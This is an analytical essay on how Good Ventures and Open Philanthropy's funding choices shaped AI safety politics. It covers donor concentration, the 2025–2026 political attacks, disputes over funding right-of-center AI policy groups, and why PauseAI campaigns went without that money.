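### What more donors would change

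Both men said they wanted more donors, but one forum user doubted that the movement could have both more donors and better public relations. The user argued that other funders would probably care less about how the whole movement looked, while a single large donor could at least limit funding for projects that might hurt everyone. For example, the user said, the FTX money had quickly gone to things that looked bad and were bad, which damaged Open Philanthropy's image along with everyone else's.

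Philosophers call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. If a harmful project needs only one donor, and each donor has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that it gets funded is 10 per cent with one donor and 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, with five who judge independently. But more donors also make a good project more likely to be funded. If each has a 50 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that it goes unfunded falls from 50 per cent with one donor to about 3 per cent with five.

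Which effect matters more depends on who suffers when a project goes wrong. If only its funder suffers, having more donors is clearly better. But Moskovitz's third premise was that the whole movement suffers, which counts against his own remedy. The forum user noted that news articles called Lighthaven an effective altruist venue even though Good Ventures did not fund it. Handing an awkward project to another donor saves Good Ventures the money and perhaps the effort, but the movement still suffers much of the embarrassment. Moskovitz replied that he wanted other people to share the work of deciding, persuading and defending, which is a benefit even if the total risk doesn't fall.

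Having more donors also does not guarantee more independent judgements. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers*, a critical article about the coming wave of AI fortunes, expected the new donors to turn to a small group of advisers such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. If they all take the same advice, those advisers can still screen out bad projects, but unusual projects will still depend on the approval of a few people. Habryka has been trying to build an alternative, and *Oliver Habryka interview* describes his project to reform grantmaking as running at $35 million a quarter.

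### The attacks that came anyway

Caution did not keep Good Ventures or its grantees out of the political fight over AI. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Fortune). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety movement, who had named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor. A spokesperson for the organization replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and believed in AI's benefits.

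Open Philanthropy's restraint somewhat affected how the article described it. Roytburg distinguished Open Philanthropy, with its more technical approach, from groups that wanted heavy regulation or a pause, but Sacks did not make that distinction.

A larger wave of attacks followed in September 2026, after an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning about AI that spread very widely. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, gathered more than 10,000 posts from X and sorted them into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult", others tied AI safety to the "woke left", and others attacked METR. All nine rose sharply just after the resignation. Many of the loudest accounts had links to the AI industry or the White House, though some had no known ties to either. Johnston is sympathetic to the groups under attack and searched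 specifically for hostile posts, so his data are better evidence of when the attacks came than of how common such views were.

Much of the hostile writing attacked respectable grantees by pointing to their funders. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* attacked the Tarbell Center, which pays journalists to cover AI inside established newsrooms, and traced a significant part of its funding to Moskovitz and Tuna. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), in the Washington Examiner, presented groups that warn about AI as controlled by Anthropic's allies. The 2023 reporting on AI advisers in Washington had used much the same method.

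METR's case suggests that avoiding a funder's money can do little to prevent criticism. By Habryka's account, METR was one of the groups that had mostly been avoiding Open Philanthropy's money. Yet Bass (2026) argued on X that METR could not be an independent judge of Anthropic's models, because Good Ventures owned Anthropic shares and paid for organisations that in turn funded METR. Less hostile coverage also mentioned funding. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) introduced Redwood Research, which had investigated a breach involving OpenAI's agents, as a nonprofit running on its Coefficient Giving grant.

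Some evidence supports Moskovitz's concern that the ideas behind work on insects, wild animals and digital minds could attract critics. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), first published in the magazine Compact, attacked the belief that every sentient being has an equal moral claim on us, wherever and whenever it lives. Much of that work rests on this belief. But the political attacks of 2025 and 2026 were overwhelmingly about AI and came when regulation was a real possibility, so dropping shrimp welfare could hardly have prevented them.

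This counts against the claim that the dropped work caused the worst trouble, at least with the press and politicians. It doesn't refute Moskovitz's rule, under which he was to keep AI safety and accept the trouble. Without the cuts there might have been even more attacks. He may also have regained the energy he wanted, though only he can say whether he did.

His fear of retribution for political work, however, looks more reasonable now than it may have in 2024. In a September letter, Doggett and Sewell (2026), two members of Congress, reminded the head of the IRS of his promise not to open audits or revoke tax exemptions for political reasons, and asked what had happened to the reply to their April letter. They were concerned with tax-exempt groups in general, but a foundation that pays for AI policy work depends on the same exemption.

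## Whether right-of-center policy groups were shut out

In the 2024 comment that listed groups he thought could no longer get funding, Habryka also wrote that, as far as he could piece together, Open Philanthropy did not want to fund anything "even slightly right of center in any policy work". He blamed Moskovitz, who he said was very active in the Democratic Party and did not want to be associated with anything that looked right-wing.

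This would be a serious problem for the field if it were true. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so a federal AI law would normally need support from both parties. That November, Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress.

Habryka had labelled the whole comment as speculation. He later said that several people at or close to Open Philanthropy seemed to agree that it was very hesitant to fund anything "right-coded", meaning associated with the political right. He offered no documents, and some of what he wrote was plainly a guess, such as his remark that he wouldn't be very surprised if a global health charity lost its funding because its chief executive endorsed Donald Trump.

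A senior figure in effective altruism answered Habryka's claim with only the words "This is false." Habryka was annoyed and drafted the reply he thought the person should have written. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had become much more hesitant to fund right-leaning political organisations, but would probably overcome this hesitation in many cases if a project looked good enough. This is much milder than his original claim and easier to defend.

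### Conservative, nonpartisan and bipartisan

People in this argument often misunderstood each other because they had different groups in mind. The Foundation for American Innovation is a conservative think tank that works on technology policy. The Horizon fellowship, which places people with technical knowledge in government and think tanks, is nonpartisan, though its fellows regularly deal with Republicans. A donor could refuse to fund the conservative think tank but willingly fund the fellowship.

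Some groups that call themselves bipartisan employ hardly any Republicans. One forum user was more comfortable than Habryka with playing politics and didn't much mind that Open Philanthropy had dropped parts of the rationality community, but thought many of the "bipartisan" projects it funded were quite left-wing in practice. As a rule of thumb, the user asked what percentage of a group's staff was Republican. The user accepted that a group whose staff is 90 per cent Democratic can do real bipartisan work, but said it may also have few Republican contacts and only a cursory understanding of what Republicans think.

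A long list of grantees who meet Republicans would not show that a conservative think tank could get a grant, and one grant to a conservative think tank would not show that the "bipartisan" groups had any influence with conservatives.

### Muehlhauser's reply

In November 2024, Muehlhauser wrote in the forum thread he had started as lukeprog that reducing catastrophic risk from AI through public policy was not inherently a liberal or conservative goal. He said that almost all the American work his team supported was nonpartisan or bipartisan and dealt with policymakers from both parties. But most people in AI governance, whether or not his team funded them, were left of center, he said, and so were most of their contacts. He therefore considered work with conservative audiences especially urgent and neglected, and said his team regularly recommended right-of-center projects to "several funders".

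A commenter noticed that Muehlhauser had not named Good Ventures as one of those funders and asked whether readers should infer anything from that. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team "some time ago" that it didn't think it was the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He added that the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift, but were a long way from Habryka's "even slightly right of center". Another user asked which kinds he meant and got no answer in the thread.

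This is the best evidence on the question because it came from the person who ran the grantmaking, who had little reason to exaggerate the restriction. It confirms that the donor imposed a restriction, but not how much the restriction covered. Habryka complained that most readers of the original post would have concluded that Good Ventures had no real objection to right-of-center grants. He had a point, because the post was accurate but left out the most important donor.

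Muehlhauser did not think the restriction should affect what people chose to work on. His team had looked for right-of-center projects for years and found only a few that seemed good enough at reducing catastrophic risk. He said the donors his team advised had millions of dollars, "maybe tens of millions", available for such work. He saw a shortage of good proposals rather than money, and invited anyone with a good proposal to apply.

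Habryka replied that, by Muehlhauser's own account, the other donors turned down most of what Muehlhauser's team recommended. He concluded that right-of-center groups would get much less money if Good Ventures wouldn't fund them, and that founders would have a strong reason not to work with the right. Muehlhauser answered that his team had consistently found funding for such work.

These statements are compatible, because a project needs only one donor to say yes. If four donors each turned down 75 per cent of projects independently, about 68 per cent would still get funded. That share would be lower if the donors had the same doubts about conservative groups. Nobody has published the actual numbers.

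The two men also disagreed about why good proposals were scarce. Habryka thought Muehlhauser's team did not meet most of the people who could do good work with conservatives, and that earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had caused this. He knew of one or two such projects that had eventually got funding with some involvement from Open Philanthropy, and his impression was that its involvement had been slightly unhelpful overall. Muehlhauser guessed that his team had simply thought those projects were weak, and he asked Habryka to refer good people to him.

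The number of applications can't settle this, because it would be small under either explanation. Suppose a Republican congressional aide is thinking of leaving her job to start an AI policy group, but hears that the field's largest donor doesn't consider itself the right funder for her kind of work. Other money may be available, but the donors are unnamed and it is mentioned in a comment on an effective altruist forum, where she is unlikely to see it. If she stays in her job, Muehlhauser's team receives one fewer proposal and can't know why.

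### The grants people argued about

The clearest case is the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative group. In June 2023, about a year before Good Ventures announced its exits, Open Philanthropy recommended $552,500 for it to support "policy research and advocacy intended to improve AI safety". So a conservative group could get Open Philanthropy's support for advocacy as well as research at that time.

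Open Philanthropy then made a second grant, of $423,500, which it labelled an "exit grant" and described as operational support. In December 2024 Todd named the foundation as an example of the many Republican-leaning think tanks that Good Ventures had stopped funding. The exit grant shows that the support ended, but the evidence that the donor's preferences were the reason is Todd's post. He was well placed to know, since he had just been helping to fill the funding gaps.

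Other evaluators still thought the foundation was worth funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) listed $518,000 for it from Jaan Tallinn, slightly more than the fund recommended for Lightcone in the same round. Three-quarters of this came from the fund's main panel, on which Todd sat, rather than from a smaller panel focused on freedom. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) listed another $777,000.

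The two recommendations from Tallinn's fund add up to about $1.3 million, compared with $976,000 from Open Philanthropy's two grants. On these figures, the foundation replaced the money it had lost. That makes it hard to argue either that Good Ventures' withdrawal destroyed the best-known conservative group in the field or that the group had simply become a poor use of money. But the foundation had to compete for Tallinn's much smaller budget with everyone else Good Ventures wouldn't fund.

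People who disagreed with Habryka offered other counterexamples, including Civita, a Norwegian think tank that Open Philanthropy had supported to discuss development policy with conservative lawmakers there. This contradicts Habryka's claim as worded, which covered "any policy work". He replied that he had obviously meant American politics, and that being right of center means something quite different in Norway. The example is weak evidence about whether American right-of-center groups were shut out, because a donor who worries about his standing among Democrats has no reason to avoid Norwegian conservatives.

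Another commenter gave more relevant examples. In 2021 Open Philanthropy had supported a criminal justice centre at the American Conservative Union, which runs CPAC, the best-known annual gathering of American conservatives. It had also made three grants for immigration policy to the Niskanen Center, which the commenter described as centrist with a libertarian bent. The grant to the American Conservative Union shows that Open Philanthropy once had no general objection to conservative organisations. But that grant came well before the change Habryka complained about and was unrelated to AI.

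For a more systematic check, Habryka gave a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants to o1-preview, an OpenAI language model, and asked it to look for right-of-center groups. He concluded that there were no counterexamples to his claim, at least no public ones. At another user's suggestion, he then ran the same search for left-of-center groups. The model included organisations that campaign for more housing, and seemed to treat animal advocacy and global health as left-wing. The other user thought that housing was not very left or right, and that the model had missed the point about animals and health, even if the people working on them do lean left. Habryka agreed that the answer wasn't great, and suspected that a closer look would find some left-leaning AI grants that the model had overlooked.

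A bigger problem than the model's labels is that finding no conservative grantees in one year means little without an estimate of how many to expect. If an impartial funder would make one such grant a year on average, it would make none in about 37 per cent of years by chance. If it would make five, that would happen in less than 1 per cent of years. Muehlhauser's claim that good proposals were scarce implies a number near the low end, while Habryka thought there were plenty of people to fund. How to interpret the result therefore depends on how much there was to fund, which is what they disagreed about. Habryka also pointed out that less than a year had passed since the change at Good Ventures, so there might have been little counterevidence even if he was wrong.

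### The reopening in October 2025

On 1 October 2025 Berger wrote, in the thread where he had announced the exits, that Good Ventures was now open to considering "a wider range of recommendations in right-of-center AI policy". He said it would judge them case by case for now, and that he hoped to set clearer limits later. Because his staff increasingly worked with other donors, he did not think the change was huge in practice.

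The word "wider" supports both sides a little. It implies that Good Ventures had already been considering some right-of-center work, as Muehlhauser had said, and had been ruling out other work that it would now consider. "Case by case" probably didn't reassure applicants much, because a group planning to hire three people for two years needs to know roughly what a donor will support before it writes a proposal. In October 2025, such a group could learn only that Good Ventures would no longer reject it automatically.

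Good Ventures' change of policy is documented, but it is hard to tell from outside whether any grants to right-of-center groups followed. The next month, Coefficient Giving replaced its database with a list of featured grants, which can't show that no such grants were made. The best-known conservative AI safety efforts of 2026 have named other backers, or none.

### Did the money make AI safety a partisan cause?

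Habryka's main worry was polarisation. He argued that policy groups would avoid working with people on the right because they expected to lose all their Open Philanthropy funding if they did. Republicans would then hear about AI risk mostly from Democrats, and AI safety would become a Democratic cause. Each step in this argument has weaker evidence than the one before.

Groups were quite plausibly afraid of losing money. Muehlhauser had confirmed a restriction with unclear limits, and a cautious director will avoid work that might fall under it. Suppose a group gets $1.6 million of its $2 million budget from Good Ventures, and a partnership with a conservative organisation would bring in another $200,000. If the director thinks there is more than a one-in-eight chance that the group would lose its Good Ventures funding over the partnership, she should expect it to lose money overall. She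 therefore has a financial reason to turn the partnership down even if she only thinks the donor might punish such work.

On the other hand, Muehlhauser wrote that Good Ventures directly funded "lots of work" that engaged with the right, including the Horizon fellows, and he expected grantees to do more of it with Republicans about to control the government. Habryka named no nonpartisan group that had lost a grant for meeting Republicans. The Foundation for American Innovation lost its support, but it was already a conservative organisation. Its case shows that a group could lose funding for being on the right, but not that a nonpartisan group could lose funding for talking to the right.

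There is less evidence that groups avoided conservatives because of their funding. The field leaned left, as Muehlhauser said, but he was describing people his team had never funded as well as those it had. Many of them came from universities and effective altruism, and would probably have leaned left whoever funded them. Open Philanthropy's earlier choices about whom to train and support may have added to the lean, but a restriction that appeared around 2024 can't have created it.

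The prediction that AI safety would become a partisan cause has done worst, at least among voters. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* cited a 2025 Pew poll in which 51 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, 82 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans wanted regulatory guardrails. (The institute has a stake in the subject, and receives money from Tallinn. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, as the article disclosed.)

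Well-known people on the left and right have also endorsed the same AI policy priorities. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, on a declaration of such priorities. The conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck had recently endorsed it, as had the left-wing politicians Bernie Sanders and Ralph Nader. Labour unions and a conservative think tank also signed it. The newspaper noted that these new allies didn't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

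Transformer reported that investors and entrepreneurs who wanted as little regulation as possible, several of whom held posts in the Trump administration, had pulled Republican policy away from the party's voters. Their influence explains the administration's early hostility more directly than the absence of a few think tank grants does. But the lack of grants may have made their work easier, because many of them regarded effective altruism as inherently left-wing, and a field with more conservative organisations would have been harder to dismiss on those grounds.

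Some people who wanted strict AI rules thought it had been right to concentrate on Democrats. A commenter under Habryka's podcast interview argued that before the 2024 election it made sense to plan for the outcome in which advocates could have some influence. The commenter expected Trump to do whatever he was paid to do on AI, and the industry had more money. On that view, conservative groups would have achieved nothing if Trump won and would not have been needed if he lost. Later events weakened this argument. Transformer reported that by the summer of 2026 the administration had moved towards a more hands-on approach, including export controls on models it considered dangerous, which gave people with access to Republicans something to influence.

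### The conservative groups of 2026

In the 2024 discussion, another forum user suggested that if Good Ventures couldn't fund right-wing work, somebody else should set up a separate, more right-wing funder to cover the areas it avoided. The user thought even $10 million to $100 million would be a useful start. Conservative money for AI regulation arrived in 2026 on roughly that scale, though much of it seems to have come from donors other than those the user had in mind.

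In March a group of conservative organisations and campaigners for children's online safety launched the Alliance for a Better Future. Its members included the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and the American Principles Project. According to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026), the alliance planned to spend at least eight figures that year on lobbying, advertising and public education. The minimum, $10 million, is about ten times the total Open Philanthropy had recommended for the Foundation for American Innovation.

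Public First Action is a bipartisan 501(c)(4) with separate political action committees to support Republicans and Democrats. Its founders include former congressmen Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat. In July it announced a $15 million project to support Republican candidates, which Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported first. More than $7 million was for advertising, which began with Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds. The group planned to add a dozen Republicans who had backed tighter controls on semiconductors and other sensitive technology. It would also pay for polls of conservative attitudes to AI.

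As a foundation, Good Ventures could hardly have paid for all this election work, so the project is weak evidence that Good Ventures left a gap. It is better evidence that Republican politicians will accept support from AI safety groups, which some people doubted in 2024.

It's also unclear who provided most of Public First Action's money. Anthropic gave the group $20 million, and it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). A 501(c)(4) doesn't have to name its donors, and Citation Needed, a site that tracks political spending by technology companies, found that the group's other backers were not public. The source of about $60 million is therefore unknown, and the group's existence doesn't establish how much of the conservative work other donors have taken over from Good Ventures.

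People working in AI safety created Humans First to reach voters they had failed to reach before. Joe Allen, who had covered AI for Steve Bannon's *War Room*, told Transformer that talks with the leaders of the Center for AI Safety began in the summer of 2025. Two of the center's staff incorporated the organisation in California in January 2026, and the center lent it money to get started. Humans First launched in March as a nonpartisan movement with a left-wing and a right-wing branch.

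Staff at the center asked around for someone to lead the right-wing branch, and Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, suggested Amy Kremer. She had founded several pro-Trump groups and helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. She became chair in April, and Humans First dropped its left-wing branch and declared itself a conservative organisation. Kremer said the left and right spoke to their supporters too differently to share one group. Allen disliked the split and quit.

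This supports Habryka's explanation for the shortage of right-of-center proposals. The center had an experienced conservative organiser within months of asking someone with conservative contacts. A funder that relied on applications from its own circles would probably never have heard from such people.

Muehlhauser had been looking for projects that would reduce catastrophic risk, and much of what Humans First does has little to do with that. Its campaigns turned to opposing data centers, a popular local cause. At the New Jersey protest that Transformer's reporter attended, hardly anyone knew much about the group beyond its name. The Alliance for a Better Future grew largely out of concern for children rather than catastrophic risk. A careful grantmaker might have talked to all these people in 2024 and still decided that none of their plans met the standard.

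The letter that Humans First published in May was much closer to the safety movement's aims. More than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, asked the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). The signatories compared AI with nuclear technology and warned of threats to critical infrastructure and the financial system. The Decoder noted that they included dozens of pastors and regional activists, as well as Steinhauser and a Future of Life Institute staff member.

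### When the donor's name is the problem

Opponents of the letter focused on funding. Jordan Schachtel of The Dossier argued that Humans First was a regulatory programme repackaged for conservatives. The Washington Examiner reported that the group's early funding had come from Open Philanthropy, but the link is indirect. Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million by early 2024, and the center made its loan to Humans First two years later. Kremer said that Moskovitz had not given the center money for several years, and that she had never taken any from him. Tallinn's money is at least as relevant, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $3.8 million for the center and its Action Fund in 2024 and 2025. Kremer told Transformer that Humans First had not yet repaid the loan, but wouldn't say how large it was.

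The criticism seems to have hurt the group somewhat. In Transformer's view, suspicion about the group's links to effective altruism and its donors played a significant part in the group's decision to become purely conservative. The change didn't satisfy the critics.

The Bull Moose Project, a group that supports Trump's "America First" politics, made the broader accusation that the effective altruism movement had hired half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover" while its staff, donors and aims remained overwhelmingly Democratic. The group was hostile, and its evidence covered much more than AI. But a supporter of AI safety, the forum user who wanted to count Republicans on the staff of "bipartisan" organisations, had made nearly the same criticism in 2024.

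Good Ventures therefore has a better defence than Muehlhauser offered at the time. He had said in general terms that some organisations could achieve more if most or all of their money came from other donors. This was probably true of a conservative AI group in 2026. A grant from one of the Democratic Party's best-known donors would have given the group's opponents an easy line of attack, and Kremer already had trouble over a loan from an organisation that he had once helped to fund. If Good Ventures had said in 2023 that it was not funding conservative groups for this reason, and had pointed their founders to donors who would, few people could have objected. Instead, the founders had to infer the reason from an exit grant and an argument on a forum.

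## Why pause campaigns went without the largest funder's money

Conservative think tanks could get a grant from Open Philanthropy in 2023, but the groups that campaign for a pause in AI development never got one, though they are small, cheap to run and openly focused on a risk that Open Philanthropy wanted to reduce. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US blames the funder's sympathy for Anthropic. Others, including some people who would welcome a pause, offer less dramatic explanations.

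### What a pause campaign is

The best-known pause campaigners are PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in May 2023, and PauseAI US, a separate organisation that Elmore runs. Both want an international treaty to halt the training of the most advanced AI systems. They hold peaceful protests and help volunteers write to politicians, and PauseAI US also has a lobbyist in Washington.

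A funder can support a pause as a policy without supporting these campaigns. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, has a team that studies how governments could carry out a global ban on superintelligent AI. A funder might pay for that research but not for protests, because it thinks a ban is worth preparing for and doubts that protests will bring one about.

Two former PauseAI participants founded Stop AI in 2024 to take more disruptive direct action. The group has blocked traffic and the entrances to OpenAI's offices. Elmore told Fortune that she had thrown the two founders out because they wanted to break the law (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

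Even people who follow the subject confuse PauseAI with Stop AI. In a forum discussion of PauseAI's faults, one critic complained about an "abysmal" press release that Stop AI had written. Another forum user accused PauseAI of disrupting a talk, then checked with a friend and learned that Stop AI had done it.

### Elmore's charge

Around the end of 2025, Elmore wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that Open Philanthropy had given her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause, either as a policy or a subject for advocacy. She said she now knew it had lied to her because it served Anthropic's interests. In the comments, she added that it had been evasive with her because it wanted Anthropic to win.

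Nobody has disputed her firsthand account of the refusal, but her explanation of the motive is an inference, and she produced no document or statement from Open Philanthropy to support it. She also did not repeat the reasons it gave her, so readers can't judge whether they were nonsensical. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have replied in public.

She had some reason to be suspicious. Good Ventures reportedly owned shares in Anthropic, and PauseAI US protests outside AI companies' offices, including Anthropic's. But investing in Anthropic doesn't always stop a donor from supporting its opponents. Jaan Tallinn also invested in the company, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes his money, gave PauseAI US several small early grants. The comparison isn't exact, because Tallinn lets other people choose the grants.

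A commenter on Elmore's post noted that a refusal could mean anything from strong opposition to a judgement that the group fell just below the bar for funding. Open Philanthropy may have wanted to protect Anthropic. It may also have thought that protests would fail or would damage the policy work it already supported.

### How little money was involved

Elmore began as an individual organiser. According to *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, gifts of about $400 to $10,000 from donors who didn't need a tax deduction let her leave her previous job. She also received a grant from Lightspeed, a programme run by Habryka's Lightcone. Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI* (2026) lists PauseAI US's 2024 revenue as $288,319, based on its tax filing.

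That November the group had only enough money to last until the end of the year. Elmore had expected more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but got nothing in its main round. She asked the public for $150,000 to cover the first half of 2025, mostly for salaries, and one supporter donated a bitcoin, then worth $90,000.

When Elmore appealed for funds in 2026, PauseAI US had three staff and a projected annual budget of $440,000, and she hoped to raise $1 million. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a $200,000 grant to raise public awareness and involve communities, equal to about 45 per cent of that budget. Elmore denied that her group had trouble raising money and thought its mix of donors was probably healthier than relying on Open Philanthropy.

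PauseAI, the international group, put its total resources since 2023 at about $600,000, for work in more than 15 countries. Longterm Wiki gives a higher figure of €715,000 in donations by December 2025, which may include money not yet spent. PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, according to Goldman. In 2026 PauseAI warned that its money would last only until October.

Open Philanthropy could afford to fund pause campaigns. Its $36 million grant to Redwood Research would fund PauseAI US at its 2026 budget for more than 80 years. But Moskovitz had argued that small grants could use up a lot of his attention and political influence, and a grant to a group that pickets technology companies is a good example.

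### The case for paying for protests

Michael Dickens made a donor's case for funding pause campaigns in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024). He reviewed 28 organisations and decided to give $30,000 to PauseAI US, about a tenth of its revenue that year. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he said he planned to give it another $40,000. As a rule of thumb, he avoided groups that Open Philanthropy had funded, because he thought it preferred respectable organisations that played down the risk of extinction.

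Dickens wrote that he didn't expect a pause campaign to work, and that he backed it because every other plan looked worse. His argument has three premises, which PauseAI shares: a pause mainly lacks political will, public pressure can create it, and few other donors will pay for that pressure.

He came to the first premise because he was pessimistic about technical research. He compared a donation to a vote, which changes the result only if the count is otherwise tied. Likewise, a donation to research on making AI safe matters only if total spending would otherwise fall just short of what a solution costs. He guessed that a solution would cost about $100 billion and that the world would spend about $1 billion. Because both guesses were very uncertain, research still had some chance of success, but in his model policy work was about three times as cost-effective as research. He called the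 numbers made up, and said research would be more cost-effective if it had close to an even chance of succeeding without government help.

PauseAI's evidence for the same premise comes from politicians. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told the group at its Brussels conference in February 2026 that she agreed with it but needed more public support before she could act. A politician who has been persuaded by a policy expert that the danger is real may still do nothing if no voters have written to her about it and an industry her government is trying to attract would object. One politician's remark is weak evidence for a general rule, though the problem she described is familiar.

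More political will is useful only if a pause is a good idea, and some people who take AI risk seriously doubt that it is. In the discussion of PauseAI's faults, Marcus Abramovitch argued that other rules, such as compulsory safety testing and a register of advanced chips, would also slow companies down and have additional benefits. A PauseAI supporter replied that none of these rules would matter unless companies had to stop when a test showed danger.

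In the same discussion, Matthew Barnett stressed the harm of delaying medical and economic progress. He would oppose a five-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, but would seriously consider supporting PauseAI if the delay cut it by 10 points. Another forum user replied that they expected a reduction of about 10 points. A funder closer to Barnett's view would have no reason to fund a pause campaign, however well run.

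### Whether public pressure works

Some research supports the second premise. In 2025, Dickens looked for the strongest studies of protests and became fairly confident that peaceful demonstrations help. But the good studies were of nationwide protests, and he found no good evidence on small ones. The evidence on disruptive protests was mixed.

Pause protests have been small. PauseAI described a London march of 300 people as the largest AI safety protest up to that point, and one critic put the usual turnout at about a dozen. Dickens admitted that the protests had produced no big visible effects in the year after his first gift, and counted this as weak evidence against them. He thought most of their expected value came from the small chance that they would grow a lot, perhaps after an accident that frightened the public. This argument is hard to test because slow growth is compatible with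 it.

Public opinion polls can be used to argue for or against protests. In a poll that Dickens cited, 56 per cent of American voters thought it would be good to slow AI progress significantly, and 27 per cent disagreed. He recognised that if people already agree, there may be less need to persuade them by protesting. PauseAI answers that scattered agreement puts little pressure on politicians, who notice people who write letters, turn up and remember the issue at the next election. This account fits the case of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed even though polls found that far more voters supported it than opposed it.

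By 2025 Dickens thought letter-writing might be the most valuable thing PauseAI US did. That May the group asked members of Congress to oppose a ten-year block on AI regulation, and it later campaigned for a bill on evaluating AI risks. Neither effort called for a pause. A funder that disliked the slogan could still have valued the letters, and could have funded them separately if the group had been willing to accept such a grant.

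### Whether anyone else would pay

Dickens overstated PauseAI US's lack of funding in 2025 by writing that it got no support from any grantmaker. Elmore listed the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among her funders, and the institute has since published its $200,000 grant. Dickens was right that few institutions would pay, though, and both PauseAI groups have run short of money.

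A lack of other funding strengthens the case for a donation only if other donors have overlooked something good. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the example that fits Elmore's account least well. In 2024 it was willing to support groups that Good Ventures avoided, such as the Foundation for American Innovation. Its recommenders had thought well enough of PauseAI US to make the early grants, yet the group received nothing in the main round. The fund had more good applicants than money, so this doesn't prove that the recommenders thought badly of the group, but it does show that PauseAI US could lose out to other applicants when Open Philanthropy wasn't making the decision.

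### Mistakes and tone

Several objections concerned the people running the campaigns, particularly in the United States. One commenter on *Where I Am Donating in 2024* called donations to PauseAI US harmful on balance and accused the group of deception. The commenter preferred PauseAI, which had corrected some claims about cybersecurity after talking with the commenter. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, Elmore acknowledged that she had described a protest incorrectly but denied lying. She said she had been handling the media almost alone, felt terrible about the error and had tried hard to fix it. She planned to have her first employee check future announcements.

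Critics also doubted that PauseAI US had enough experience in Washington. One compared it to an amateur who joins a professional football team and makes the other players cover for his mistakes. Its lobbyist, Felix De Simone, had worked on state environmental campaigns and met about 60 legislative offices in Massachusetts and California, where both of his main bills passed. By November 2024 he had spoken to 16 congressional offices, many of which had never heard of the risk of losing control of AI. That was a reasonable start for a junior lobbyist, but a funder could fairly have preferred someone who already knew Congress.

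Abramovitch objected mainly to the tone. He remembered protesters calling the heads of AI companies evil, then checked a video and found that the protesters had chanted that the companies "sucked" and that two of the companies' leaders were reckless. He still thought the chants were juvenile and unlikely to win allies. Another forum user thought they were tame for a protest.

Elmore's manner online has caused more trouble. In her post about Open Philanthropy, she told effective altruists that they had lost the plot and were tedious to deal with. When one reader objected, she accused him of threatening to stop caring about the problem. A third person pointed out that the reader had worked with De Simone on a project in favour of grassroots lobbying and was the sort of person she might want to hire. Someone else defended her anger, saying it attracted people who were tired of the movement's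 politeness.

The international group has since withdrawn its support from Elmore's organisation, according to the title of *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. One commenter there suggested that a funder might offer Elmore a deal in which she would give the PauseAI US name to the international group.

Open Philanthropy turned her down in 2023, before most of these quarrels, so they can't explain that decision. They are better reasons for not reconsidering it later. They also apply much more to one organisation than to pause campaigns in general. A funder that wanted such a campaign could have supported PauseAI or looked for someone else to start one.

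The blogger Scott Alexander raised a different risk in the comments on Dickens's 2024 post. He thought the outcome might depend on how much effort AI companies put into safety when AI was improving fastest. If company leaders had come to associate safety with people who hated them, they might put in less. He leaned towards supporting activism that achieved a lot relative to the goodwill it lost, and was most optimistic about preparing for a pause campaign to be run later, when the danger would be more obvious.

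Dickens replied that this relied on several strong assumptions, including that safety was a fairly easy problem and that company leaders were open to persuasion. PauseAI's more practical answer is that a movement has to exist before it is needed. If Alexander is right about the timing, that is a reason to fund volunteers and local chapters now and save the angry protests for later.

### Do demands for a pause hurt modest proposals?

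Elmore thought PauseAI US could be useful without winning a pause. She expected most of its benefit to come from moving the Overton window, the range of ideas that people treat as respectable. If PauseAI US asked for a worldwide halt, a group that asked only for safety tests would look reasonable by comparison.

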